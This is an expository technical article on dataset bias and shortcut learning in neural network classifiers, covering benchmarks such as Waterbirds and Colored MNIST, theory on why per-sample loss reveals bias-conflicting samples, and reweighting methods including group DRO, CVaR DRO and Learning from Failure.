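# Using per-sample performance to keep neural networks from learning dataset bias

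## What is dataset bias, and how is it measured?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each possible label. In supervised training, engineers collect samples (inputs with known correct labels) and adjust the network's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until its predictions fit those labels. Dataset bias is a strong correlation in the training data between the label and an attribute other than the one the network is meant to learn. If almost every photograph of a cow also shows grass, then grass predicts the label "cow" nearly as well as the animal does, and the network may come to rely on the grass. Since about 2020, researchers have developed training methods that counter this by using the network's performance on individual training samples to find the few where the correlation does not hold.

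*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many such cases. A shortcut here is a decision rule that relies on the wrong attribute and fails where the correlation does not hold. The attribute it uses (the grass) is the spurious attribute, and the feature that should determine the label (the cow) is the core feature. In one case, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess reasonably well because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others. The people assembling the dataset probably would not have thought to list the token as a risk.

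Ordinary testing does not reveal that a network has learned dataset bias, because the training and test sets are usually random splits of one collection and share the same correlations. Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example with pictures of stars and moons, in which the stars are always at the top right or bottom left. A simple network learned the location instead of the shape. It did well on test pictures with the same layout but did no better than random guessing once the layout changed. They also argue that collecting more data of the same kind does not solve the problem, since very large datasets still contain systematic biases.

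### What standard training minimises

Training needs a number for how wrong the network is on a single sample: the loss. For classification the usual choice is cross-entropy,

loss = −ln p,

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A confident right answer with p = 0.95 costs 0.05. An even guess between two labels (p = 0.5) costs 0.69, and a confident wrong answer, which leaves only p = 0.05 for the correct label, costs 3.00.

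Empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, is the standard way to train. It looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over all n training samples as small as possible:

J(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ),

where ℓ is the loss on input xᵢ with label yᵢ. Every sample has the same weight.

Now suppose that a shortcut gives the right label for 95% of the training samples, and that a network always follows it with 95% confidence. The loss is 0.05 on the samples the shortcut gets right and 3.00 on the rest, for an average of about 0.20. This is less than a third of the loss from guessing, even though the network has learned nothing about the task. The 5% of samples that the shortcut gets wrong account for three quarters of the remaining loss, but the ERM objective depends only on the total.

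### The four groups of Waterbirds

The usual illustration is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for the purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (oceans and natural lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so the background is a spurious attribute that correlates with the core feature, the bird.

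A group is all the samples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute. For example, two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The counts below are from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023). The last column shows how a rule that uses only the background would perform.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Accuracy of the background rule |
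|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |

The rule predicts "landbird" for every forest background and "waterbird" for every lake or ocean. It is right on the 3,498 landbirds on land and the 1,057 waterbirds on water, which together make up 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95.0%. The 240 errors are all the landbirds on water and all the waterbirds on land. Nam, Cha and colleagues introduced the terms for these two cases in *Learning from Failure* (2020). A sample is bias-aligned if the shortcut classifies it correctly and bias-conflicting if it doesn't.

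Average accuracy barely registers a failure of this kind, so researchers report worst-group accuracy as well. They compute the accuracy separately on each group and take the lowest figure:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of P(prediction = y | g).

For the background rule this is 0%. (So it is for a classifier that answers "landbird" to everything, which still gets 77% of the training images right, because landbirds are that much more common.)

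Trained networks usually fall somewhere in between. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time, on Waterbirds with ERM. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but 60.0% on its worst group. It made no errors on the training images, even on the 56 waterbirds in forests. It had fitted those rare pictures without learning enough from them to classify new ones reliably.

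Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set, so that the rare groups would have enough images for a stable measurement. The background rule would score 50% on that test set. To get an average that reflects the training distribution, they weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. The 97.3% average is weighted this way.

### Other ways to put a number on it

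Worst-group accuracy suits datasets with a handful of groups. Ten labels and ten values of the spurious attribute make a hundred groups, and Nam and colleagues measure accuracy on two other test sets instead. Their main example is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit usually appears in its own colour. The unbiased evaluation set contains the same number of images for every pairing of digit and colour. The bias-conflicting set leaves out the aligned pairs, in which the digit has its usual colour. A rule based only on colour would be right on ten of the hundred pairings, so it would score 10% on the first set and 0% on the second, however well it did in training.

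These sets also show that accuracy on unbiased data falls as the correlation gets stronger. An ordinary network scored 77.6% on the unbiased set when 95% of its training images were bias-aligned, and 35.3% when 99.5% were. The formula in the appendix of *Learning from Failure* divides the bias-conflicting images evenly among the nine other colours, so in the 99% version each of those colours appears on only about 0.11% of a digit's images.

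The measures so far describe a trained model. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, measure the dataset itself. For a label y and an attribute value a they compute

B(y, a) = P(a | y) / P(a),

which says how much more common the attribute is among samples with that label than in the data as a whole. They take the largest value over all pairs as the bias level. In Waterbirds, water backgrounds make up 26% of all training images and 95% of the waterbird images, which gives 3.67. Pairs with B above 1 count as bias-aligned and pairs with B below 1 as bias-conflicting. This definition needs no particular shortcut rule, an advantage on the less tidy datasets.

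### The common benchmarks

Six datasets recur in this literature.

| Benchmark | Label | Spurious attribute | Strength of the correlation in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 95% of each kind of bird on the matching background |
| CelebA hair colour | Blond or not blond | Gender of the person | 24% of women blond, 2% of men |
| Colored MNIST | Digit, 0 to 9 | Colour of the digit | 95% to 99.5% of images in the digit's usual colour, depending on the version |
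| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object, ten classes | Type of image corruption, such as frost | 95% to 99.5% of images with the class's usual corruption, depending on the version |
| MultiNLI | Whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither | Negation word in the second sentence | 76% of pairs with a negation word are contradictions, 30% of the others |
| CivilComments | Toxic or non-toxic comment | Mention of a demographic identity | 16% of comments with a mention toxic, 8% of the others |

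Researchers built the bias into Waterbirds, Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, so they could set its strength. Later work such as *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021) reuses the four versions of Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, in which 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 5% of samples are conflicting. In the other three datasets, the correlation was already in the data. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and CivilComments contains comments on online articles. MultiNLI's sentence pairs are crowdsourced, and *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) traces much of the bias in such data to crowdsourcing. For example, crowd workers tend to delete words from the first sentence when they need to write one that follows from it. Adding "no" or "never" is presumably a quick way to contradict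 it.

The naturally occurring correlations are weaker than those in the constructed sets, and their samples divide less neatly into aligned and conflicting. CelebA has 162,770 training images, and the rule "women are blond, men are not" would be right on only 55% of them, while answering "not blond" every time would be right on 85%. ERM training therefore does not favor the first rule, and the results of Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, suggest that the network does not learn it. They count both blond men and non-blond women as minority groups because both go against the correlation. Yet non-blond women are the largest group in the dataset, and their ERM model classified 95.1% of them correctly, compared with 47.2% of blond men. For practical purposes, the bias-conflicting samples in CelebA are the 1,387 blond men.

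Negation words occur in only about 7% of MultiNLI's training pairs, so the shortcut can help on at most a small part of the data. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) point this out in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They also observe that CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments combine the spurious correlation with a large imbalance between the labels themselves. Only 11% of the CivilComments training comments are toxic. The rare label, as well as the spurious attribute, may contribute to a low score on a rare group there, and worst-group accuracy alone cannot separate the two effects.

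CivilComments also exists in two versions. The one in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for shifts between training and test data, records eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Combining these with the two labels gives sixteen groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities. The coarser version records only whether a comment mentions any of the eight, which gives four groups. LaBonte and colleagues decline to compare results from the two versions, and the same caution applies when comparing other papers.

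Small test groups make accuracy scores noisy. The CelebA test set contains 180 blond men, so a single photograph changes the accuracy for that group by more than half a percentage point. At an accuracy around 80%, the standard error from sampling alone is about three points, so a lead of one or two points on this benchmark is weak evidence that one method is better than another. Waterbirds has larger test groups, but LaBonte and colleagues note that some of its labels are wrong.

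### Why not simply label the groups?

A group label records which group a sample belongs to. If every training sample had one, correcting the bias would be fairly straightforward. Engineers could sample equally often from every group, or use group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to networks large enough to fit all their training data. Group DRO minimises the highest average loss of any group, rather than the average loss over all samples, so training focuses on the group where the network is doing worst.

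Labels for the spurious attribute are hard to get. Annotators need to know what the attribute is, and Nam and colleagues point out that identifying it can take a research project. To establish that image classifiers relied on texture more than shape, researchers had to synthesise images and run experiments on them. Annotators then have to label the whole training set. For the toxicity task, Liu and colleagues note, this means marking every demographic identity mentioned in each comment, and the training set has about 269,000 comments. LaBonte and colleagues add that privacy or fairness concerns can prevent annotation, which seems likely when the attribute is a person's religion. Dharmasiri and colleagues observe that the right group may also be ambiguous. Waterbirds avoids these problems only because its makers chose the backgrounds themselves.

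The methods in this family train a biased model, one that is likely to follow the shortcut, and record which training samples it gets wrong or fits with a high loss. They use this record in place of the missing group labels, which are harder to obtain, and then give those samples more weight in training or a larger share of the training set.

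## Why would a sample's loss show that it contradicts the shortcut?

A high loss on a training sample only means that the network has not fitted it yet. Treating it as a sign that the sample is bias-conflicting assumes that the network learns the shortcut before the core feature, so that for a while it does well only on the samples that the shortcut gets right. Experiments and some theory support this assumption, though not for every shortcut or at every point in training.

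### Harmful and harmless bias

Each Colored MNIST image has two attributes, digit and colour, and either can serve as the label. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam and colleagues trained one network to predict the digit and another to predict the colour, using data in which 99% of the images were bias-aligned. They compared each with a network trained on data in which digit and colour were uncorrelated, and did the same for object and corruption in Corrupted CIFAR-10. All accuracies below are for the unbiased evaluation set.

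| Label | Correlated attribute | Accuracy after unbiased training | Accuracy after biased training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 96.41% | 50.34% |
| Colour | Digit | 100.0% | 99.97% |
| Object | Corruption | 80.00% | 22.72% |
| Corruption | Object | 99.62% | 98.34% |

Digit and colour are equally correlated whichever one is the label, but the correlation does harm only when the digit is the label. Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if it lowers accuracy on unbiased data and benign if it doesn't. They argue that a bias is malignant when the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the core feature. Colour and corruption both reach close to 100% accuracy after unbiased training, which is consistent with this explanation, but final accuracy is a rough measure of how easy something is to learn.

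The wider tendency goes by the name of simplicity bias: networks trained by gradient descent tend to find simple functions before complex ones. Shah and colleagues gave an extreme demonstration in 2020, which *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts. Each of their images joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to determine the label. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit. Swapping the photograph for another did not change their predictions, and neither larger networks nor ensembles helped. (The 2026 work does report finding networks that respond to the photographs, by looking at the strongest components of what they have learned.)

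The meaning of "simple" here is unsettled. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of training, describes two accounts. In one, networks first learn differences between the class averages, then how features vary together, and only later more complex statistics. In the other, they learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. The paper also raises the possibility that networks merely favour patterns that occur often in the training data, and that such patterns happen to be simple.

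### The two loss curves

Nam and colleagues found better evidence for the order of learning by recording the training loss separately for aligned and conflicting samples. Under a malignant bias, the loss on aligned samples quickly drops to almost zero. The loss on conflicting samples first rises and starts to fall only when the aligned loss is already near zero. Under a benign bias, the two curves are almost indistinguishable.

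This rise in loss is expected if the network is learning the shortcut. Before training, a digit classifier gives each of the ten digits a probability of about 10%, so its loss on every image is about ln 10 = 2.30. Suppose most zeros are red, and the network learns to give red images a 95% probability of being a zero. If it spreads the other 5% evenly, it gives a red seven a 0.56% probability of being a seven, so its loss on that image is 5.19, higher than before training.

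The loss on conflicting samples falls later because cross-entropy corrects the network's output for each sample in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. The correction is large for a badly fitted sample and shrinks toward zero as the fit improves. If 99% of the samples are aligned, their combined corrections outweigh those from the conflicting 1% until p on the aligned samples reaches about 0.99, after which the conflicting samples have more influence on the parameters.

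### A condition for the losses to split

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) proves a condition under which the gap between the two losses grows. The paper uses this theorem to motivate a method for selecting training data, but the theorem is also interesting on its own.

Let the label y and the spurious attribute a each be +1 or −1. A sample is aligned if a = y, and α is the share of aligned samples. The network returns a single number h, positive if it favours the label +1 and negative if it favours −1. The margin m = y·h is then positive when the network is right, and the loss is

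ℓ = ln(1 + e^(−m)).

A margin of zero is an even guess, with a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Two more quantities, β^c and β^s, stand for the strengths of the core and the spurious feature. They measure how far a training step on one sample moves the output on another through the feature in question. The condition is

β^s(2α − 1) > β^c.

If it holds, there is a period at the start of training in which aligned samples have a loss below ln 2 and conflicting samples a loss above it. (Strictly, this is the loss at the expected margin, which averages over random starting parameters.)

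To see why, consider what the first training steps do to the output on one particular sample. Every training sample pushes the network towards its own label. Through the core feature these pushes all agree, and they raise the margin at the rate β^c/2. The factor of one half is the initial value of 1 − p. Through the spurious feature they partly cancel. A share α of the samples teaches the network that the attribute indicates the label, the remaining 1 − α teaches it the opposite, and the net effect is α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1. This moves the output towards whatever label the attribute suggests, which helps an aligned sample and hurts a conflicting one:

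aligned: dm/dt = ½[β^c + β^s(2α − 1)]

conflicting: dm/dt = ½[β^c − β^s(2α − 1)].

Expected margins start at zero, so the signs of these two rates decide which side of ln 2 each loss moves to. Here are the values for a spurious feature twice as strong as the core feature (β^c = 1, β^s = 2):

| Aligned share α | 2α − 1 | β^s must exceed | Initial margin growth, aligned | Initial margin growth, conflicting |
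|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.11 β^c | +1.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 5 β^c | +0.7 | +0.3 |

At α = 0.95, the spurious feature needs to be only slightly stronger than the core feature, so a factor of two is more than enough. At α = 0.6, it would have to be five times as strong. If it were only twice as strong, both losses would fall from the start, and a rule that flagged every loss above ln 2 would flag nothing. The aligned loss would still fall faster, because the two rates differ by β^s(2α − 1) whether or not the condition holds, so in this idealised model one could still rank the samples by loss.

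With real samples a small difference is easily lost, because some birds are easier to recognise than others. Fazla and Hashemi also treat this case, giving each sample k its own strengths. The loss on a conflicting sample then rises at first only if

β^s_k / β^c_k > S_c / S_s,

where S_c is the sum of all the core strengths, and S_s is the sum of the spurious strengths with the conflicting samples counted as negative. A waterbird that stands out clearly against an indistinct forest may therefore have a falling loss from the first step. It is bias-conflicting, but its loss would not give it away.

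The proof relies on some strong assumptions. The main one is the neural tangent kernel regime, the limit of an infinitely wide network. For each pair of samples, the kernel measures how much a training step on one changes the output on the other. It stays constant throughout training in this limit, but changes in a network of ordinary width as the network learns new features. Fazla and Hashemi also assume that separate sets of parameters handle the core and the spurious feature, that the initial outputs are symmetric around zero, and that the data follow a spiked covariance model, in which a few strong directions carry the signal. In their simplest version, only two patterns remain in the kernel, one that follows the label and one that follows the attribute.

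The theorem also gives no estimate of how long the split lasts. The proof uses only the slopes at the very start, which guarantee only that the split lasts for some interval.

Fazla and Hashemi trained a realistic network, a ResNet-50, on Waterbirds. They tracked its average output for landbirds on land when it was given the whole picture, the bird alone and the background alone. The output for the background settled much faster than the output for the bird. This supports the claimed order of learning, but it does not test the threshold.

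*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2023) proves an earlier, similar result for a wide two-layer network. Early in training, the network behaves almost like a linear model, and a spurious feature's contribution grows in proportion to its squared magnitude times the difference between the number of examples with that feature in each class. For water backgrounds in Waterbirds, that difference is 1,057 waterbirds minus 184 landbirds, or 873. The bird's own contribution grows with all 1,113 waterbirds, so the background would need about 1.3 times the bird's squared magnitude to grow faster. Yang and colleagues prove that the network's output nearly separates the majority groups from the minority groups in this phase if the difference in group size is large enough relative to the noise.

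### How long does the signal last?

Yang and colleagues identified their groups after only one or two epochs (passes through the training data) on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST. The networks used for Waterbirds and CelebA had already been trained on a large photo collection. For a network trained from scratch on a subset of ImageNet, they show the groups at epoch 8, when it had learned to associate green leaves with insects.

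LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow the process further and without the fixed kernel. They analyse a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of samples. The label depends on whether two input bits are the same or different, so neither bit predicts it alone. A third bit usually agrees with the label and serves as the shortcut. The network's use of this bit grows exponentially, and the margins soon gather around two values of similar size, positive for aligned samples and negative for conflicting ones, so the loss clearly separates the two groups.

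What happens next depends on how rare the conflicting samples are. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if the share of conflicting samples shrinks fast enough as the number of input bits grows, accuracy tends to 100% on aligned samples and 0% on conflicting ones. This holds even after enough training that the network would have learned the core feature without the shortcut. When the conflicting share is larger, some neurons in their simulations learn the core feature later, and the network then classifies both kinds of sample correctly. They prove this only for an idealised single neuron.

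Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculate how much a learned shortcut slows the core feature down. Suppose that part of the network already follows the shortcut with the confidence that minimises the loss, which is α. The aligned samples, a share α of the data, each have a remaining pull of 1 − α. The conflicting samples, a share 1 − α, each have a pull of α. Together that makes 2α(1 − α), compared with ½ in an untrained network, so the gradient for the core feature shrinks to a fraction

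4α(1 − α)

of what it would be without the shortcut. This is 96% for α = 0.6, 19% for α = 0.95 and 2% for α = 0.995. A stronger correlation therefore makes the losses split more easily and also keeps them apart for longer.

The gap between the two time scales can be large even in a linear classifier. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) exactly solve the training dynamics of such a classifier for data in two clusters. In their main example, the shortcut is right on 90% of the samples. The classifier first aligns with the shortcut, then turns away from it towards the core rule on a time scale about 160 times as long. They also find that, in a setting without a shortcut, the more variable group has the lower loss early in training, but the better-represented group can end up with the lower loss.

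These last three analyses assume that the network trains on new samples at every step. On a benchmark, it trains on the same few thousand images repeatedly and can lower the loss on the conflicting ones by memorising them. By the end of training there may be no errors left to flag, as with Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 on Waterbirds.

### Shortcuts that the network does not learn first

The more serious objection is that, for some harmful shortcuts, there is no period of training when the network has learned the shortcut but not the core feature. Qiu and colleagues built artificial tasks in which they could set the complexity of both the shortcut and the core feature. In one version, each feature was a parity, the product of several inputs that are each +1 or −1. Parities get much harder to learn with every added input. With four inputs in the shortcut and ten in the core feature, the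 network learned the shortcut long before the core feature, and its early errors identified the conflicting samples well.

In the other version, Qiu and colleagues used staircase functions, which add up terms of increasing length (x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on), so that learning each term helps with the next. The network learned the two features at the same time. They compared the samples that early-stopped models flagged with the true conflicting samples using the Jaccard score, which is the number of samples in both sets divided by the number in either. The score stayed below 0.5, both here and on a harder image task. For two sets of equal size, that means fewer than two thirds of the flagged samples were truly conflicting. Repeating the flagged samples in training did not improve worst-group accuracy.

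Qiu and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks resemble the parity case, because their shortcuts are so much simpler than their core features. If so, good results on Colored MNIST or Waterbirds are weak evidence that a method can handle a shortcut about as hard to learn as the task. Such a shortcut can still do harm, since in their experiments even spurious features almost as complex as the core feature considerably slowed learning of the core feature.

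A shortcut may even be the harder of the two. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. A rule costs L bits to write down, plus D extra bits for every sample to make up for its imperfect predictions, so its total cost on N samples is L + N·D. If the core rule is longer but predicts better, it becomes the cheaper one when

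N > (L_core − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_core).

For example, a core rule that takes 10,000 more bits but saves 0.2 bits per sample gives a net saving above 50,000 samples. The same reasoning also covers shortcuts that are more complex than the core feature and predict the training labels better. Marty and colleagues construct one by adding watermarks from a bank of random patterns, which a network has to memorise before they become useful. Their theory predicts that a network will rely on these watermarks only when it has a lot of data. The theory concerns the amount of data, not the order in which a network learns features within one training run. If that order is similar, though, the network would learn the core feature first, and early losses would not reveal this shortcut.

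The order in which a network learns features also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser used to train large language models. In their account, SGD learns features one at a time, strongest first, while Muon learns them all together. They added one bright pixel to each MNIST image, at a position that indicated the digit, then tested on images where the pixel and digit disagreed. The network trained with SGD mostly classified these images by the digit, while the one trained with Muon mostly used the pixel. When the pixel was brighter, however, the Muon-trained network recognised digits better than the SGD-trained one.

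The optimiser and learning rate matter too. According to *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), the widely used optimiser Adam has less of a simplicity bias than SGD. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that when models were trained on Colored MNIST with large learning rates, sudden big updates undid their growing reliance on colour. The paper tentatively attributes these updates to errors on conflicting samples. A biased model trained with Adam or a large learning rate may well rely less on the shortcut, which is good for its accuracy but makes its losses less useful for identifying conflicting samples.

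The order in which data arrive can also matter. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that models trained early on images with a highly predictive texture often failed when texture and object later disagreed. Models did better if the same texture was visible but less predictive early on. Blurring or otherwise degrading the images often didn't prevent the failures if the texture still predicted the label. On natural images, the benefit of a less predictive start was short-lived, because further training on data rich in the shortcut quickly restored the model's reliance on it. A network can therefore pick up a shortcut after it has learned something better, and a record of its early errors would miss this.

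## How do the main methods turn errors into weights?

An algorithm must decide how much extra weight to give high-loss samples, and for how long. CVaR DRO recomputes the weights at every step from the losses of the network it is training. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one and sets the weights by comparing their losses. Just Train Twice (JTT) sets the weights once, after a first training run.

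### With group labels: group DRO

Group DRO needs a group label for every training sample and keeps one weight q_g per group. At each step, the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues draws a sample, multiplies its group's weight by exp(η·ℓ), where ℓ is the sample's loss, rescales all the weights to sum to 1, and takes a gradient step scaled by q_g. If one group's loss stays at 3.00 and another's at 0.05, a hundred updates of each with the usual η = 0.01 multiply the ratio of their weights by about 19. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm, which switched directly to the group with the highest current average loss, unstable in practice. Waterbirds needs only four such weights, each based on at least 56 images. The method also needs strong regularisation or early stopping, because once a network fits every training image perfectly, no group has a higher training loss than the others.

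### CVaR DRO: the worst-fitted fraction

Without group labels, one can still minimise a worst case by taking the samples with the highest losses, whatever group they belong to. CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. Here it is the average loss over the worst-fitted fraction α of the training set. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define it as a maximum over sample weights qᵢ:

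J(θ, α) = max over q of Σᵢ qᵢ · ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ), where qᵢ ≥ 0, Σᵢ qᵢ = 1 and qᵢ ≤ 1/(αn).

Because each sample's weight is capped at 1/(αn), the maximum is reached by putting equal weight on the αn samples with the highest losses and none on the rest. Without the cap, all the weight would go to the single sample with the highest loss. Setting α = 1 gives ERM.

This objective is appealing because it covers groups nobody has identified. If a group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, spreading the weight evenly over it stays within the cap, so the group's average loss can't exceed the CVaR.

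An equivalent form is easier to compute:

J(θ, α) = min over η of { η + (1/(αn)) · Σᵢ max(ℓᵢ − η, 0) }.

The best η is a threshold that separates the worst fraction α from everything else, and only samples above it contribute to the gradient.

On Waterbirds, α = 0.2 selects 959 of the 4,795 images and gives each of them five times its usual weight. Only 240 training images are bias-conflicting, so at least three quarters of the selected images are bias-aligned. The weighting still penalizes confident reliance on the background. A network that follows the background with 95% confidence has an average loss of about 0.20, but its CVaR is 0.79, which is worse than the 0.69 for an even guess. Lowering its confidence to 75% reduces its CVaR to 0.56. With α = 0.1, conflicting images make up half of the selected set, and a network that uses only the background can do no better than an even guess.

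By this calculation, α = 0.1 should work better than 0.2. But when Liu and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on Waterbirds, 0.2 gave the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, with only a small gain over ERM. Something other than the objective seems to limit the method.

One candidate is the difference between loss and accuracy. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, consider classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input, and count errors instead of cross-entropy. For these they prove that

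CVaR error = min{1, error rate / α}.

The worst fraction α of samples contains all the errors, or as many as fit, so the classifier with the fewest errors overall also has the lowest CVaR error. Suppose one classifier follows the background and makes 240 errors on the Waterbirds training set, getting every bias-conflicting image wrong. Another makes 300 errors but gets about 94% of each of the four groups right. At α = 0.2, their CVaR errors are 25% and 31%, so the classifier that follows the background scores better. At α = 0.012, roughly the share of the smallest group, both have a CVaR error of 100%.

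*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) had reached a similar conclusion for a wider family of worst-case objectives: training with them still tends towards a classifier that is optimal for the training distribution. Neither result rules out a gain in worst-group accuracy, since networks train on cross-entropy and the groups are not simply the worst-fitted samples. But they do remove the expectation that a lower CVaR must bring one. (Zhai and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing at random among several classifiers for each prediction. If five classifiers are each 90% accurate and no sample fools more than one of them, the CVaR error at α = 0.1 falls from 100% to 20%.)

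Another candidate is the approximation used to compute CVaR in practice. Sorting the whole training set at every step would be too slow, so Levy and colleagues compute CVaR on each small random batch, which in effect means using only the batch's highest losses. For convex losses (those with a single valley, unlike a neural network's), they prove that the batch version underestimates the true CVaR by at most order 1/√(αn), where n is now the batch size. In their experiments with linear models, the error was negligible even for batches of ten.

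Liu and colleagues adapted this implementation for their comparison. On Waterbirds they used batches of 64, so α = 0.2 leaves about 13 images per step. A batch contains about three conflicting images on average, and nearly half the batches contain no waterbird on land. On CelebA they used batches of 128 and α = 0.00852, the exact share of blond men. That leaves 1.09 images per step, so a single photograph gets 92% of the weight and the bound guarantees almost nothing.

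The objective can also depend heavily on individual samples. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) proves that if losses are heavy-tailed, meaning a few samples can have extreme losses, replacing one training sample can change which of two models has the lower CVaR. The probability of drawing a training set where this happens is at least of order n^(1−p)/(log n)², where n is the size of the training set and the theorem assumes that the loss has a finite moment of order p. When p is close to 1, this bound shrinks only slowly as n grows.

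### Learning from Failure: a second network that stays biased

LfF trains a biased network, f_B, to find the conflicting samples and a debiased network, f_D, to learn from them. Both start untrained and train on the same batches, but users keep only f_D. At each step, the algorithm updates f_B, then computes a weight for every sample in the batch and uses these weights to update f_D.

The biased network minimises generalised cross-entropy,

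GCE = (1 − p^q) / q,

where p is the probability of the given label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0 this becomes −ln p, the ordinary cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is simply 1 − p. To see its effect on training, differentiate it:

∇GCE = −p^(q−1) ∇p = p^q · (−∇p / p) = p^q · ∇CE.

The gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by p^q, a factor that is close to 1 for samples the network already fits and close to 0 for samples it gets badly wrong.

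Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) designed the generalized cross entropy loss to stop networks from fitting mislabelled samples, as described in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*. *Learning from Failure* uses the loss to stop the biased network from fitting bias-conflicting samples.

In the earlier Colored MNIST example, a network has learned to give red images a 95% probability of being a zero. The correction to the network's output is 1 − p under cross-entropy and p^q(1 − p) under GCE, where q = 0.7 is the value Zhang and Sabuncu used.

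| Image | p | Cross-entropy | GCE | Correction with cross-entropy | Correction with GCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red zero (aligned) | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| Red seven (conflicting) | 0.56% | 5.19 | 1.39 | 0.994 | 0.026 |

The red seven's correction is 20 times as large as the red zero's under cross-entropy, but only about half as large under GCE. If 99% of the images are aligned and p for the red seven stays at 0.56%, the conflicting images outweigh the aligned ones under GCE only once p on the aligned ones passes 99.97%, compared with about 99% under cross-entropy. GCE therefore pushes the network much less toward learning the digits.

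#### The weight for the debiased network

The second network trains with ordinary cross-entropy, and each sample's loss is multiplied by

W(x) = CE_B / (CE_B + CE_D),

where CE_B and CE_D are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and the debiased network on that sample. Suppose the debiased network is still at an early stage and gives the correct digit a probability of 40% on both images, for a loss of 0.92.

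| Image | CE_B | CE_D | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red zero (aligned) | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Red seven (conflicting) | 5.19 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The red seven, a conflicting image, gets 16 times the weight of the red zero, an aligned one. With 99 aligned images for every conflicting one, this raises the conflicting images' share of the total weight from 1% to about 14%.

The formula also limits how much each sample can add to the second network's loss. The weighted loss W·CE_D equals CE_B·CE_D/(CE_B + CE_D), which is always smaller than CE_B. The red zero can therefore add no more than 0.05, however badly the second network does on it. Although this limit is low for aligned samples, the second network reached about 80% on both aligned and conflicting samples in the training curves for Colored MNIST.

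Each sample's loss fluctuates from one pass to the next, so Nam and colleagues compute W from a moving average of that loss (*Learning from Failure*, appendix).

#### What happens without the amplified bias

Nam and colleagues also trained f_B with ordinary cross-entropy, leaving everything else unchanged. The table gives accuracy on the unbiased evaluation set for models trained on data in which 99% of the images were bias-aligned.

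| Dataset | ERM | LfF, biased network trained with cross-entropy | LfF, biased network trained with GCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 50.34% | 49.90% | 74.01% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 22.72% | 25.15% | 41.37% |

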